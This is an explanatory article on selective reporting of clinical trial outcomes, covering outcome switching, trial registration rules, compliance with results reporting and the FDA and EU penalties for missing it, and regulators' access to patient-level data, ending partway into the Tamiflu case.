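A trial can be published without its unwelcome results. For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues obtained the protocols that two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. They compared the protocols of 102 trials with the 122 resulting articles and checked 3,736 outcomes.

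Of the 82 trials that named a primary outcome in the protocol or the published article, 51 (62%) had at least one major discrepancy between the two. The article demoted a primary outcome in 26 trials and omitted one in 20. In 12 trials it promoted a lesser outcome to primary, and in 11 it introduced a primary outcome that was not in the protocol. Some trials had more than one of these discrepancies. None of the articles mentioned the changes.

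The odds of full reporting were also 2.4 times as high for outcomes showing a significant benefit as for non-significant ones. If half of the non-significant outcomes were reported in full, about 71% of the significant ones would be.

Whether researchers swapped primary outcomes to get better results is less clear. Of the 51 trials with discrepancies, the changes favoured significant results in 16 and non-significant results in 14. The rest were mixed or impossible to classify. Some protocols were vague, and a non-significant result is sometimes welcome, such as when a company hopes to show that its drug causes no more harm than another. A 2015 review of later research found that switching favoured significant outcomes in half the trials in the eight studies that looked at direction.

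Chan and colleagues wrote to all 102 research teams to ask whether they had left out any outcomes. Of the 49 that replied, 42 said no, although the documents showed that all 42 had left some out.

### COMPare and the replies it received

By 2015 most major journals required researchers to register their trials, so readers could often check an article against a dated plan. A group at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine set out to make this check as articles came out and to ask the journals to correct the record. Their study, *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. All five journals were listed as endorsing the CONSORT guidance, which allows researchers to change outcomes if they declare and explain the change, so COMPare counted declared changes as correct reporting.

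The articles COMPare checked correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. On average, each also added about five outcomes without identifying them as new. COMPare found undeclared discrepancies in 58 trials (87%) and sent a letter about each. The 87% may overstate the problem, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to trigger a letter and the average trial had planned 12. In 13 trials (19%), the article left out a primary outcome altogether, which is a more serious fault. COMPare did not address in its letters whether the changes made the treatments look better.

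The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days, by which time many readers had probably lost interest. *The BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all seven of theirs online. *The BMJ* issued the only formal correction to a trial's outcomes.

The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to follow CONSORT, and that readers could compare the documents themselves, which had taken COMPare's researchers one to seven hours per trial. Both journals that rejected every letter said they lacked space for every planned outcome, yet they had printed unplanned ones. *JAMA* considered errors in a register mainly the responsibility of the people who run it.

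*Annals* argued that a plan can prove wrong and that specifying outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". This is a fair point about changing a plan, but it does not justify keeping the change from readers. The journal also preferred protocols to register entries as a record of the plan, yet none of its five trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. It warned readers not to rely on COMPare's assessments and said the project merely looked for identical wording. COMPare denied that it did so, and had posted its coding for every outcome online. Among the 756 discrepancies, critics and trial teams found two errors that COMPare accepted.

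In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) examined the replies from 20 of the trial teams. They judged that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements, though Goldacre and his colleagues were themselves parties to the dispute. Some researchers wrote about how hard trials are to run, or said that the missing outcomes would not have changed the main finding. Others raised better objections. The team behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for treatment-resistant high blood pressure, answered that it had published its analysis plan before the database was locked and the trial unblinded. If the blinding held, the researchers could not have seen which outcomes favoured a drug before choosing them, which answers much of the worry about bias. But COMPare had found three different sets of outcomes for the trial in two registers and a protocol, and readers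 could not have learned this from the article.

Another team correctly objected that COMPare inflated its totals by counting the same symptom score at 3, 6 and 12 months as separate outcomes. But a researcher who can choose which month to report after seeing the data has several chances of a favourable result.

### Who withholds results, and why

A company that withholds a failed trial protects its sales, and reboxetine's maker was slow even to list its trials. But in most cases outsiders cannot tell who kept a result out of print. Turner and colleagues did not know whether the companies had failed to submit their negative trials or journals had rejected them. KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials* reports that Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal*, said the journal had tried since 2002 to publish more negative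 results, and that they made up a third of the trials it published in 2003. That suggests a well-run negative trial could be published in a leading journal, at least by 2003.

Researchers without a product to sell also leave results unpublished. *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment* followed up trials of psychotherapy for depression funded by the US National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research. Of the 55 funded trials that began, 13 (24%) led to no publication. The average effect compared with control groups was 0.52 in the published trials and 0.20 in the unpublished ones. The published average was a third higher than the combined average of 0.39, about the same inflation as for the older antidepressants. However, the unpublished average is based on only six comparisons and could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.51.

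The Danish trials support the same conclusion. Chan and colleagues found no link between a trial's funding and how strongly its reporting favoured significant outcomes. When they asked researchers why they had left out results on benefits, 23 teams gave reasons, most commonly that the result was not significant, that the journal lacked space or that the outcome was not clinically important. A later survey, *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, reports the same three reasons. A researcher may sincerely believe that a null result is uninteresting and work on another paper instead. The missing result will still make the next meta-analysis overstate the treatment's benefit, just as it would if a company had hidden the trial on purpose.

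## Registering trials before they start

Trial registration means entering a trial and its main design in a public register before the first patient enrols. This gives researchers the list they need to identify unpublished trials. In *Publication bias* (1986), Simes showed that including unpublished trials changed conclusions about treatments for ovarian cancer, and proposed an international register of all trials. Turner noted in *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database* (2004) that calls for registers went back to at least 1974. By 2004 hundreds of registers existed, but they were often voluntary and uncoordinated.

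A 1997 US law required registration of trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. It led to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, which opened in 2000. The requirement was hard to enforce. Turner cites a study that found only 48% of 127 company-sponsored cancer trials that met the criteria were on the register.

### A lawsuit, a journal rule and two laws

In June 2004 New York State's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) for fraud over its antidepressant paroxetine, sold in the United States as Paxil. He accused the company of concealing trials in which the drug worked no better than placebo in children and adolescents, and might have made suicidal thoughts more likely. The suit was the first to argue that suppressing negative results was illegal, according to KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged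 Concealment of Paxil Trials*. *Registering transparency* (Fernández-González, 2023) quotes a 1998 internal company memo, which said it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that one of these trials had not demonstrated efficacy. The 2001 journal article on that trial concluded that paroxetine was effective and well tolerated in adolescents.

GSK settled within three months for $2.5 million and set up a public register of its trials. According to *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register* (Dyer, 2004), this was the first comprehensive register in the industry. A spokeswoman told CBS News that the company had already released the data through posters, letters and meetings, and was settling to avoid the cost of litigation. Spitzer relied on the law against fraud, which worked against GSK but did not oblige any other company to register a trial.

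In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose 11 member journals included the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, announced that the journals would consider a trial for publication only if its researchers had registered it. For trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration* required registration by the time the first patient enrolled. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005. A non-profit organisation had to run the register, and the public had to be able to search it free of charge, so a company's own website did not qualify.

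This rule is effective largely because sponsors must register a trial by the time the first patient enrols, before they know whether it will succeed. A sponsor that wants to be able to publish a success in a leading journal must therefore also register the trials that turn out to be failures. Companies and researchers resisted at first, but Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, described the eventual response as overwhelming. In 2006, GSK still argued that early disclosure would let rivals copy innovative ideas, and that sponsors should sometimes be able to delay it.

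The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 then extended the legal duty to register to most later-stage trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices. Sponsors must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, whether or not they intend to publish. The act also requires them to post results, and sponsors that fail to comply face fines.

In the European Union, a sponsor can't lawfully start a drug trial without creating a record of it. Under the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, adopted in 2014 and applied since January 2022, the sponsor applies for approval through a single portal, which feeds a public database.

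### What an entry contains

The standard contents come from the World Health Organization (WHO), which in 2006 also launched a platform linking registers around the world. ICMJE adopted its list of 20 fields in *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005). The list has since grown to 24. Here are the original 20, filled in for the imaginary trial of a tablet against heart attacks:

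| Field | Entry for the tablet trial |
|---|---|
| Trial number; registration date | Both issued by the register |
| Other identifying numbers | The company's own study code |
| Funder; primary sponsor; secondary sponsors | The company; the company; none |
| Contact for patients; contact for scientific questions | A named person for each |
| Short title; scientific title | The scientific title names the drug, the disease and the outcome |
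| Ethics approval | Yes |
| Condition | Coronary heart disease |
| Interventions | The tablet, by generic name or company code, against placebo, for two years |
| Main entry criteria | Adults over 50 with no previous heart attack |
| Study type | Randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled, two parallel groups |
| Expected start date | The date the first patient should enrol |
| Target sample size | 2,000 |
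| Recruitment status | Open or closed |
| Primary outcome | Heart attack within two years |
| Key secondary outcomes | Hospital admission for chest pain within two years |

The outcome fields must include the planned time of each measurement, so that the sponsor can't pick the most favourable date afterwards. Entries in other registry fields can also be too vague. In May 2005, some drug companies were entering "investigational drug" as the name of their product, which didn't help people search for it. De Angelis and colleagues warned that the journals would treat uninformative fields as inadequate registration.

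None of the 20 fields covers the statistical analysis. A reader would need the protocol or the statistical analysis plan to find out, for example, that the article on desvenlafaxine had changed the planned way of accounting for patients who dropped out.

Sponsors can edit their entries during a trial, and ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the earlier versions. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* draws on 147,377 versions of 11,908 entries, or about 12 per trial. A changed outcome is therefore recorded with its date, but readers will see the change only if they open the entry's history. The register also accepts new entries at any time, even for finished trials, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A trial number in an article shows that the trial was registered, but readers must check the dates to learn whether this happened before the first patient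 enrolled.

US law exempts phase 1 trials, the small first tests of a drug's safety and how the body handles it, from registration. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) also exempts small feasibility trials of medical devices. A company that abandons a drug after a bad phase 1 trial may therefore leave no entry on the US register. Other rules partly fill the gap. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Clinical Trial Requirements*, the National Institutes of Health expects every trial it funds to be registered, whatever the phase. The EU's regulation also covers phase 1, although many details of those trials stay confidential for longer. ICMJE exempted phase 1 trials at first too, and it let editors decide case by case about studies of disease biology because it feared slowing innovation.

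### Results before and after registration

If registration stops researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results, fewer trials should find a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this pattern in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

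Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to call that measure the primary outcome, about half of the later trials could have reported success, close to the earlier share.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later drugs were not compared with stronger alternatives, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Industry had supplied money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which would be more likely to raise the success rate than to lower it. A shortage of good new drugs also seems unlikely, because nearly all the treatments had already passed earlier tests. But ordinary care for heart patients has improved, which leaves less room for any treatment to improve their health further. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials,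 whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The later trials were also more likely to measure illness or death, while many earlier ones had measured stand-ins such as blood pressure or artery width. That shift does not seem to explain the fall. Going by the outcomes listed for each trial, successes among trials that measured illness or death also fell, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

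The dates are a more serious difficulty. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them probably registered after they had begun enrolling patients. Registering midway can still prevent researchers from switching outcomes after unblinding, but it makes this comparison a poor test of registering trials before they start. Kaplan and Irvin also say that their design can't establish cause.

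Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, took a different approach and searched the results on ClinicalTrials.gov for signs of manipulation. They converted 12,621 p-values for primary outcomes, from 4,977 trials, into z values. If researchers were nudging near misses over the line, there would be a spike just above the 1.96 cutoff, and other researchers have found such spikes in academic journals. Adda and colleagues found none in the register. (They had first removed Colgate-Palmolive's trials, which gave a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of 150 results, apparently by mistake.)

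Smaller companies' results did look suspicious in phase 3 trials, the large tests on which approval mainly depends. Their results became abruptly more common at the cutoff and stayed more common above it, as one would expect if some of these companies were leaving out results that fell short. The jump did not appear for secondary outcomes, where less money is at stake.

The share of industry results that were significant also rose between phases, from 45.7% in phase 2, which tests a drug on fewer patients, to 70.6% in phase 3. Some of that rise is innocent, because companies drop drugs that do badly in phase 2. Adda and colleagues matched phase 2 trials to later trials of the same drug for the same disease, and estimated how much dropping these drugs would raise the share of significant results. This left 3.4 points of a 21.9-point rise unexplained for the ten largest companies, and 18.4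 points of a 25.8-point rise for smaller ones. Part of the unexplained rise may also be innocent, since phase 3 trials are usually larger and so detect real effects more often.

The smooth distribution around the cutoff is reassuring about the results that sponsors post. It can't show that registration made sponsors report honestly, because Adda and colleagues had no unregistered trials for comparison, and the spikes in journal results may partly reflect editors' preference for significant findings.

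### Late entries and shifting outcomes

Registering trials before they start has become much more common. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* found that, among trials led by German university hospitals and listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, the share registered in advance rose from 33% of those that started in 2006 to 75% of those that started in 2018. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found a rise from 52% of trials that finished collecting their main data in 2014 to 71% of those that finished in 2017.

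Late registration seldom prevents a trial from being published. In *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026) followed 176 trials submitted to the journal between 2019 and 2021 without proper registration. Researchers had registered 146 of them late, with a median delay of 193 days. Another 23 were not on any register, and 7 were on one that ICMJE does not accept. Journals published 155 of the trials (88%), 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow ICMJE's rules. Only 24 of the 155 articles openly disclosed the registration problem.

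*The BMJ* had also begun asking authors whether they had registered in advance. Of the 72 who answered but had registered late, 60 said yes. Some may have confused registration with ethics approval, or have relied on the 21-day grace period in US law. The grace period can explain only a few cases, because about nine in ten of the late registrations in the 2019–2021 group came more than 19 days after the first patient enrolled. These trials are weak evidence of how common late registration is, because editors had already flagged them as suspect. They are also weak evidence about drug companies, because for-profit funders had paid for few of them.

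A sponsor can also make a late registration look on time by changing the trial's recorded start date. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* found this in 235 of 11,908 trials (2.0%). In 158 of those, the date was changed after the trial had finished. Some of the changes may be honest corrections, but anyone who checked only the current entry would have thought the trial was registered on time.

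Even when a trial is registered early, the published article may not match the plan. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 papers covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one primary outcome that differed between the plan and the publication. Results varied so widely across the papers that a new paper could plausibly find anything from 10% to 68%, and many papers did not say whether the researchers had disclosed the change. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a study of trials in gastroenterology and liver disease, 76 of 285 registered trials (27%) had a major mismatch, most often in when the outcome was measured.

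Comparing an article only with the latest version of the trial's registry entry can miss most changes to primary outcomes. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* examined 122 trials. Primary outcomes changed between the first and last versions of the entry in 87 trials (71%), but differed between the last version and the article in only 9 (7%).

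*Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* found 51 trials with substantive changes to their outcomes. One team logged its changes during enrolment, 31 after collecting the last data on the primary outcome, and 19 after publication. In 46 of the 51 trials, neither the register nor the article disclosed the change. Some teams may have changed their plans earlier and updated the register late, but an outsider can't distinguish that from picking an outcome after seeing the results.

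Registration makes missing trials and switched outcomes detectable, but someone still has to compare the records and act on what they find. COMPare compared them, but most of its letters went unpublished. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* describes a separate experiment in which sending peer reviewers the registration details of the manuscripts they were judging did not reduce mismatches.

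People who pool trials can apply a stronger sanction because they decide which ones to count. In *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment*, reviewers of covid-19 treatments checked registration dates before accepting a trial as evidence. They had no concerns about 109 trials, could not settle 28, and marked 51 for exclusion. Of those 51, 12 had never registered and 39 had registered late, including 11 that registered only after the trial ended. But 16 of the late ones had registered within 30 days of starting, so a strict rule may throw out some sound trials.

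## Making sponsors report results: deadlines, reminders and fines

A register entry shows that a trial exists, but not how it turned out. The maker of the imaginary heart tablet could register its trial on time, find no benefit and never publish the result. The 2007 US act that extended compulsory registration therefore also requires sponsors to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, even if no journal publishes them. The EU has a similar rule. Many sponsors miss the deadlines, and US and EU regulators have relied on letters and emails to get them to post overdue results.

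### What sponsors must post, and when

In the United States, a sponsor must report results within one year of the primary completion date, the day the last patient has the final check for the primary outcome. In the tablet trial, this would be the last patient's two-year visit. The sponsor submits summary data in a fixed structure, including the number of patients enrolled and their characteristics at the start, according to Xtalks' *FDA Urges Over 2,200 Sponsors and Investigators to Submit Missing Trial Results*. The National Library of Medicine then checks the entry's quality. Trials that US law exempts from registration are also exempt from reporting results, and a sponsor can get a certificate of delay if the FDA has not yet approved the product or the new use.

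The EU requires sponsors to upload a scientific summary and a summary for laypeople to its new register, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). Both are due within a year of the trial's end, or within six months if children took part. Sponsors can ask for an extension in advance. The register publishes most results immediately, but the European Medicines Agency (EMA) holds back the results of one category of adult trials until 30 months after they end.

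### The American record from 2018 to 2026

For ten years after the 2007 act, people disagreed about which trials had to report. The US government settled most of this in a detailed rule that took effect in 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked all 4,209 trials they could identify as due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 2,686 of them (63.8%), but met the deadline for only 1,722 (40.9%). The share of trials reported on time stopped rising in mid-2018.

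Companies did better than universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors. Their odds of reporting at all were 1.62 times as high, and their odds of reporting on time were 3.08 times as high. If non-commercial sponsors met the deadline for 30 of every 100 trials, companies would have met it for about 57. US government agencies had the worst record, reporting 31.4% of their trials on time. Experience mattered even more than the type of sponsor. The odds of reporting were 17 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. A large company probably has staff whose job is to file results, while a hospital doctor with one trial may not know about the deadline.

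Overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored them. Some companies may be withholding bad results on purpose, but trials may also stay unreported because the small firms that sponsored them have closed.

In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. On 30 March it had sent messages asking more than 2,200 companies and researchers to comply voluntarily for more than 3,000 trials. Results for some of those trials may already have been going through the library's quality check. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, the lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026) replied that in their experience the usual causes were missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over whose job it was.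 Neither Makary nor the lawyers gave figures on motives. For judging a drug, the reason results are missing matters less than whether they are worse than the posted ones. The FDA said that negative results often go missing, so the public record shows too many successes, but its announcement gave no figures for this.

### Why the FDA and an outside tracker disagree

DeVito and his colleagues also set up a public website, now run by Oxford's Bennett Institute, that lists each overdue trial and its sponsor. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, cites a widely used independent tracker, probably this one, in its article *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026). According to that tracker, 21.5% of results are missing.

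The gap between 21.5% and 29.6% probably arises because each side counts different trials. The law covers a trial only if it meets several conditions, one of which can depend on whether the trial is part of an application to market a drug or to test a device. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps that information confidential. When the Oxford team would need it to tell whether the law covers a trial, they exclude the trial to avoid wrongly accusing its sponsor. They also exclude trials whose entries have missing or contradictory data. Sponsors that keep careless entries may well be worse at posting results, so excluding their trials would lower the share with missing results.

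An invented example shows how few extra trials this would take. Suppose the tracker counts 1,000 trials, 215 of them (21.5%) without results, and the FDA adds 250 doubtful ones, 155 of them without results. The FDA's figure would be 370 out of 1,250, or 29.6%. The real explanation may be more complicated, because the FDA did not say in its announcement which years its figure covered or how it divided between drugs and devices.

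Uncertainty about which trials the law covers also slows enforcement. The FDA can send a reminder to any sponsor whose results look overdue, but it must establish that the sponsor broke the law before it can issue a formal notice. TranspariMED blames the law, which it says is badly written and forces officials to search each trial's files. The FDA told *Undark* magazine that it had chosen automated emails because case-by-case review takes more resources.

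DeVito and colleagues note, however, that the law makes sponsors responsible for their own entries, so a sponsor that looks overdue because it entered the wrong data has broken the law anyway. They counted cautiously and still found 1,523 trials without results in 2019, far more than the FDA has ever pursued.

### From a private letter to a daily fine

The FDA's formal procedure has three steps, which Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) sets out:

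1. The FDA sends a "pre-notice", a letter that asks the sponsor to check whether results are due and gives it 30 days to post them.
2. If results are still missing and the FDA concludes that the sponsor owes them, it issues a Notice of Noncompliance, puts this on its website and allows another 30 days.
3. The FDA may then seek a fine of up to $10,000 for all violations in the case, plus up to $10,000 for each further day of delay.

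At that rate, a sponsor that failed to comply for another year would owe more than $3.6 million. The amounts Congress set rise with inflation, and the daily maximum had reached $12,103 by 2019. The government can also act on a sponsor's grants, seek an injunction or prosecute.

In practice few cases get past the first step. By April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to Wicks and Clissold. The FDA's public list, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, also had eight entries in July, for five companies, two doctors and a foundation. The column for fines was empty. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported two more letters, sent in October to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma. If these were formal notices, as the headline suggests, and the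 FDA issued no others in between, the total is ten. An undated paper by the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) gives a total of five, which matches the number of dated notices on the FDA's list between July 2023 and December 2024.

DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. That is a theoretical maximum, since most sponsors would presumably have posted their results long before the daily fines accumulated.

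### Europe: half on time, or fewer than a tenth missing?

Till Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED, led the first study of whether sponsors were posting results on the EU's new register. The study, which Bruckner describes in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* (2026), covered the first 234 trials in phases 2 to 4 with results due. A letter to the European Medicines Agency from Health Action International (2026) and 19 other groups breaks down the failures:

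| What the researchers found | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full results, on time | 116 | 49.6% |
| Full results, late | 20 | 8.5% |
| Scientific document without patient numbers or without all primary outcomes | 47 | 20.1% |
| Full scientific results but no lay summary | 4 | 1.7% |
| No scientific document | 47 | 20.1% |

The inadequate documents were as common as the missing ones. Some stated that the sponsor had never analysed the results, or was still doing so. Others had key outcomes blacked out, and a few left it unclear whether any patient had enrolled. Bruckner says sponsors could upload such files because regulators never checked their contents. A law that required AI developers to publish their test results would have the same weakness if nobody read the system cards.

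The agency's own figures, published in September, look much better, with fewer than 10% of due trials missing results, according to *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026). Both sets of figures can be right, because Bruckner's study counted only complete results posted on time, while the agency appears to count any upload, even if late or incomplete. By that count, 47 of the 234 trials would lack results because they had no scientific document, or 51 if a missing lay summary also counted as a failure. The failure rate would fall from about half to 20–22%.

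Extensions may account for part of the remaining gap. Outsiders can't see which sponsors have received one, so they may class a trial as overdue when its deadline has moved. The figures also come from different times. Since the study, more trials have fallen due, and some sponsors may have posted overdue results. The 234 trials were an early sample from a register that now holds more than 8,400 trials in the same phases, so the later figure may be more typical, but it doesn't measure how many of the documents are usable.

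In its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), sent in July, the EMA promised to publish the figures, improve its guidance and help each country track its own trials. It had also started sending reminders by direct email as well as inside the register. The tracking should help, since one national regulator had told TranspariMED that it could not identify overdue results. Bruckner credits the agency with choosing a meaningful measure, but sees no sign that repeated reminders lead to a formal warning.

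Any fine would have to come from a national regulator, because the European agency runs the register and the member states supervise the trials. RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, a trade digest, reported on seven countries with the power to impose fines. Three had not yet set a penalty. Most of the others had set maximums of €25,000 to €50,000, and Belgium's maximum was €250,000. A fine of €50,000 is small compared with the cost of a large drug trial.

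### Reminders or fines

Bruckner expects the FDA's messages to get hundreds of missing results reported, because similar prompting worked in Europe. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found that half of trials on the EU's older register had broken the reporting rule. According to RAPS, the European Medicines Agency then gave national regulators lists of overdue trials, the regulators contacted the sponsors, and reporting improved. Reminders also cost little, and they suit universities, where TranspariMED thinks the lack of career rewards for writing up a failed trial is a bigger problem than deliberate concealment.

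Other campaigners and scholars want the FDA to use its powers. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania told the *New York Times* that the agency should "just drop the hammer on this". Christopher Morten of New York University, who led a petition for fines, worried that the messages would be "more symbolic than substantive". DeVito and colleagues argued in 2020 that compliance would improve only when regulators routinely imposed fines.

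The best evidence for a tougher approach is the first formal notice, which the FDA sent to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021. The company had not responded to the FDA's earlier communication, but it filed the results of its negative study within a day of the notice, according to RAPS's *Another drug firm faces potential fines*. UAEM also describes the notices as highly successful. These are only a handful of cases, and they support only the public threat of fines, because nobody has tried imposing one.

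Reporting in the United States has also improved without any fines, contrary to what DeVito and colleagues predicted. The share of due trials with no results was 36% in 2019 and is now 21.5%, according to the tracker that TranspariMED cites. But that share can fall just because sponsors have had more time to report old trials, and doctors choosing treatments in the meantime would not have had those results. DeVito told RAPS in 2021 that about 70% of covered trials eventually reported, but fewer than 40% did so within a year, which was no better than in 2019.

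Reminders and fines are compatible, and Bruckner himself has asked when a European regulator will impose the first fine. Reminders should prompt sponsors that forgot or misunderstood the requirement to report, leaving the FDA fewer trials to review by hand. They are unlikely to persuade a company that has decided to withhold a result, unless it believes a notice will follow. TranspariMED plans to request the list of companies and universities that received the March messages, count how many have since posted their results, and name those that have not.

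## Outside access to study reports and patient-level data

The results posted on trial registers are mostly totals. A doctor who doubts them can't tell from the register how the investigators decided what counted as a heart attack, or why the statisticians left some patients out. This information is in the clinical study report and the patient-level data, which for decades hardly anyone outside companies and regulators could read.

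### What each layer of evidence lets a reader check

An outsider who wanted to check the result of the imaginary tablet trial could learn different things from each source:

| Source | What it contains | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | A few pages of results, as the authors chose to present them | Whether the conclusions follow from the figures in the article |
| Register entry | Dated outcomes, earlier versions and sometimes summary results | Whether the trial is missing from journals and whether its primary outcome changed |
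| Clinical study report | Usually the protocol, the analysis plan, the planned analyses and accounts of serious side effects | How doctors diagnosed heart attacks, who dropped out and why, and what the article omits |
| Patient-level data | A coded record for each participant | Whether the totals are right and whether another reasonable analysis gives the same answer |

Suppose a trial's statisticians had excluded forty patients who stopped taking the trial drug because it made them dizzy. A careful reader of the study report would find this out, but only someone with the patient-level data could include those patients again, count their heart attacks and see whether the drug still looked better than placebo.

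Patient-level data are of limited use without the study report, because a column of ones and zeros for "heart attack" doesn't show how the diagnosis was made. The data also don't show whether hospital staff entered the right figures. Inspectors check that against the original medical records.

### What regulators receive

The patient-level data that companies send to the FDA generally come in standard electronic formats. One set of files holds the measurements as the investigators collected them, and another holds the variables that the company's statisticians derived from those measurements. FDA reviewers can therefore recalculate the main result, change how the analysis treats dropouts or look at a subgroup that the company did not report.

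European regulators have relied mainly on companies' own analyses. According to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, applicants usually submit summaries or PDF listings of individual records. Reviewers must extract the figures from these listings before they can run any analysis. EU regulators already have the power to request the electronic data but have not done so routinely.

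In 2022 EMA began a pilot in which companies could volunteer patient-level data with their applications. EMA's interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, covers the first five applications. In a survey of participants, 83% saw some benefit in having the data from the start, such as understanding the application better or having fewer questions for the company. Among those asked about inspections, 93% thought the data could help, for instance by showing sooner which hospitals to visit. The national agencies needed more people skilled in statistical programming and biostatistics.

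These are opinions about a few applications, and EMA did not say whether any reanalysis had changed a decision. A voluntary pilot is also a poor test of whether reanalysis detects misleading results, because a company with something to hide is unlikely to take part.

The pilot has grown slowly. *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (Psarelli, 2025) lists ten applications by June 2025: six full applications to sell a drug, two for biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs) and two for changes to existing approvals. The total had reached 13 by December 2025, according to EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026). EMA has extended the pilot indefinitely and planned a follow-up report for the last quarter of 2026.

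A new EU pharmaceutical law may make submitting patient-level data routine. Under the European Commission's original proposal, companies would submit these data with every first application to sell a drug. *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), from the children's medicines network EPTRI, reports that the European Parliament gave the law its final approval on 25 November 2026 and that most of it will apply from December 2028. A law firm's summary from March, Ropes & Gray's *Unpacking the EU Pharma Package* (2026), notes that the package expressly permits EMA to use personal health data from trials. That permission is weaker than a requirement for companies to submit the data. Still, EMA has been preparing for routine submission, with a target of 2028, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical Trial Raw Data*.

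### Tamiflu

Oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, treats influenza. Governments stockpiled it in the 2000s in case of a pandemic, hoping it would prevent pneumonia and hospital admissions as well as shorten the illness. Britain spent £424 million on its Tamiflu stockpile, according to its National Audit Office, and the United States spent more than $1.3 billion on antiviral drugs for its reserve.

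Much of the case that Tamiflu (oseltamivir) reduces flu complications came from one article, *Impact of oseltamivir treatment on influenza-related lower respiratory tract complications and hospitalizations* (2003), by Kaiser and colleagues, several of whom worked for Roche. They pooled ten Roche trials. Among infected patients, 4.6% of those on Tamiflu had a chest complication that led to antibiotics, compared with 10.3% on placebo. A Cochrane team led by the epidemiologist Tom Jefferson relied on this analysis in a 2006 review. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that only two of the ten trials had appeared in journals, so the reviewers had accepted a result they could not check.

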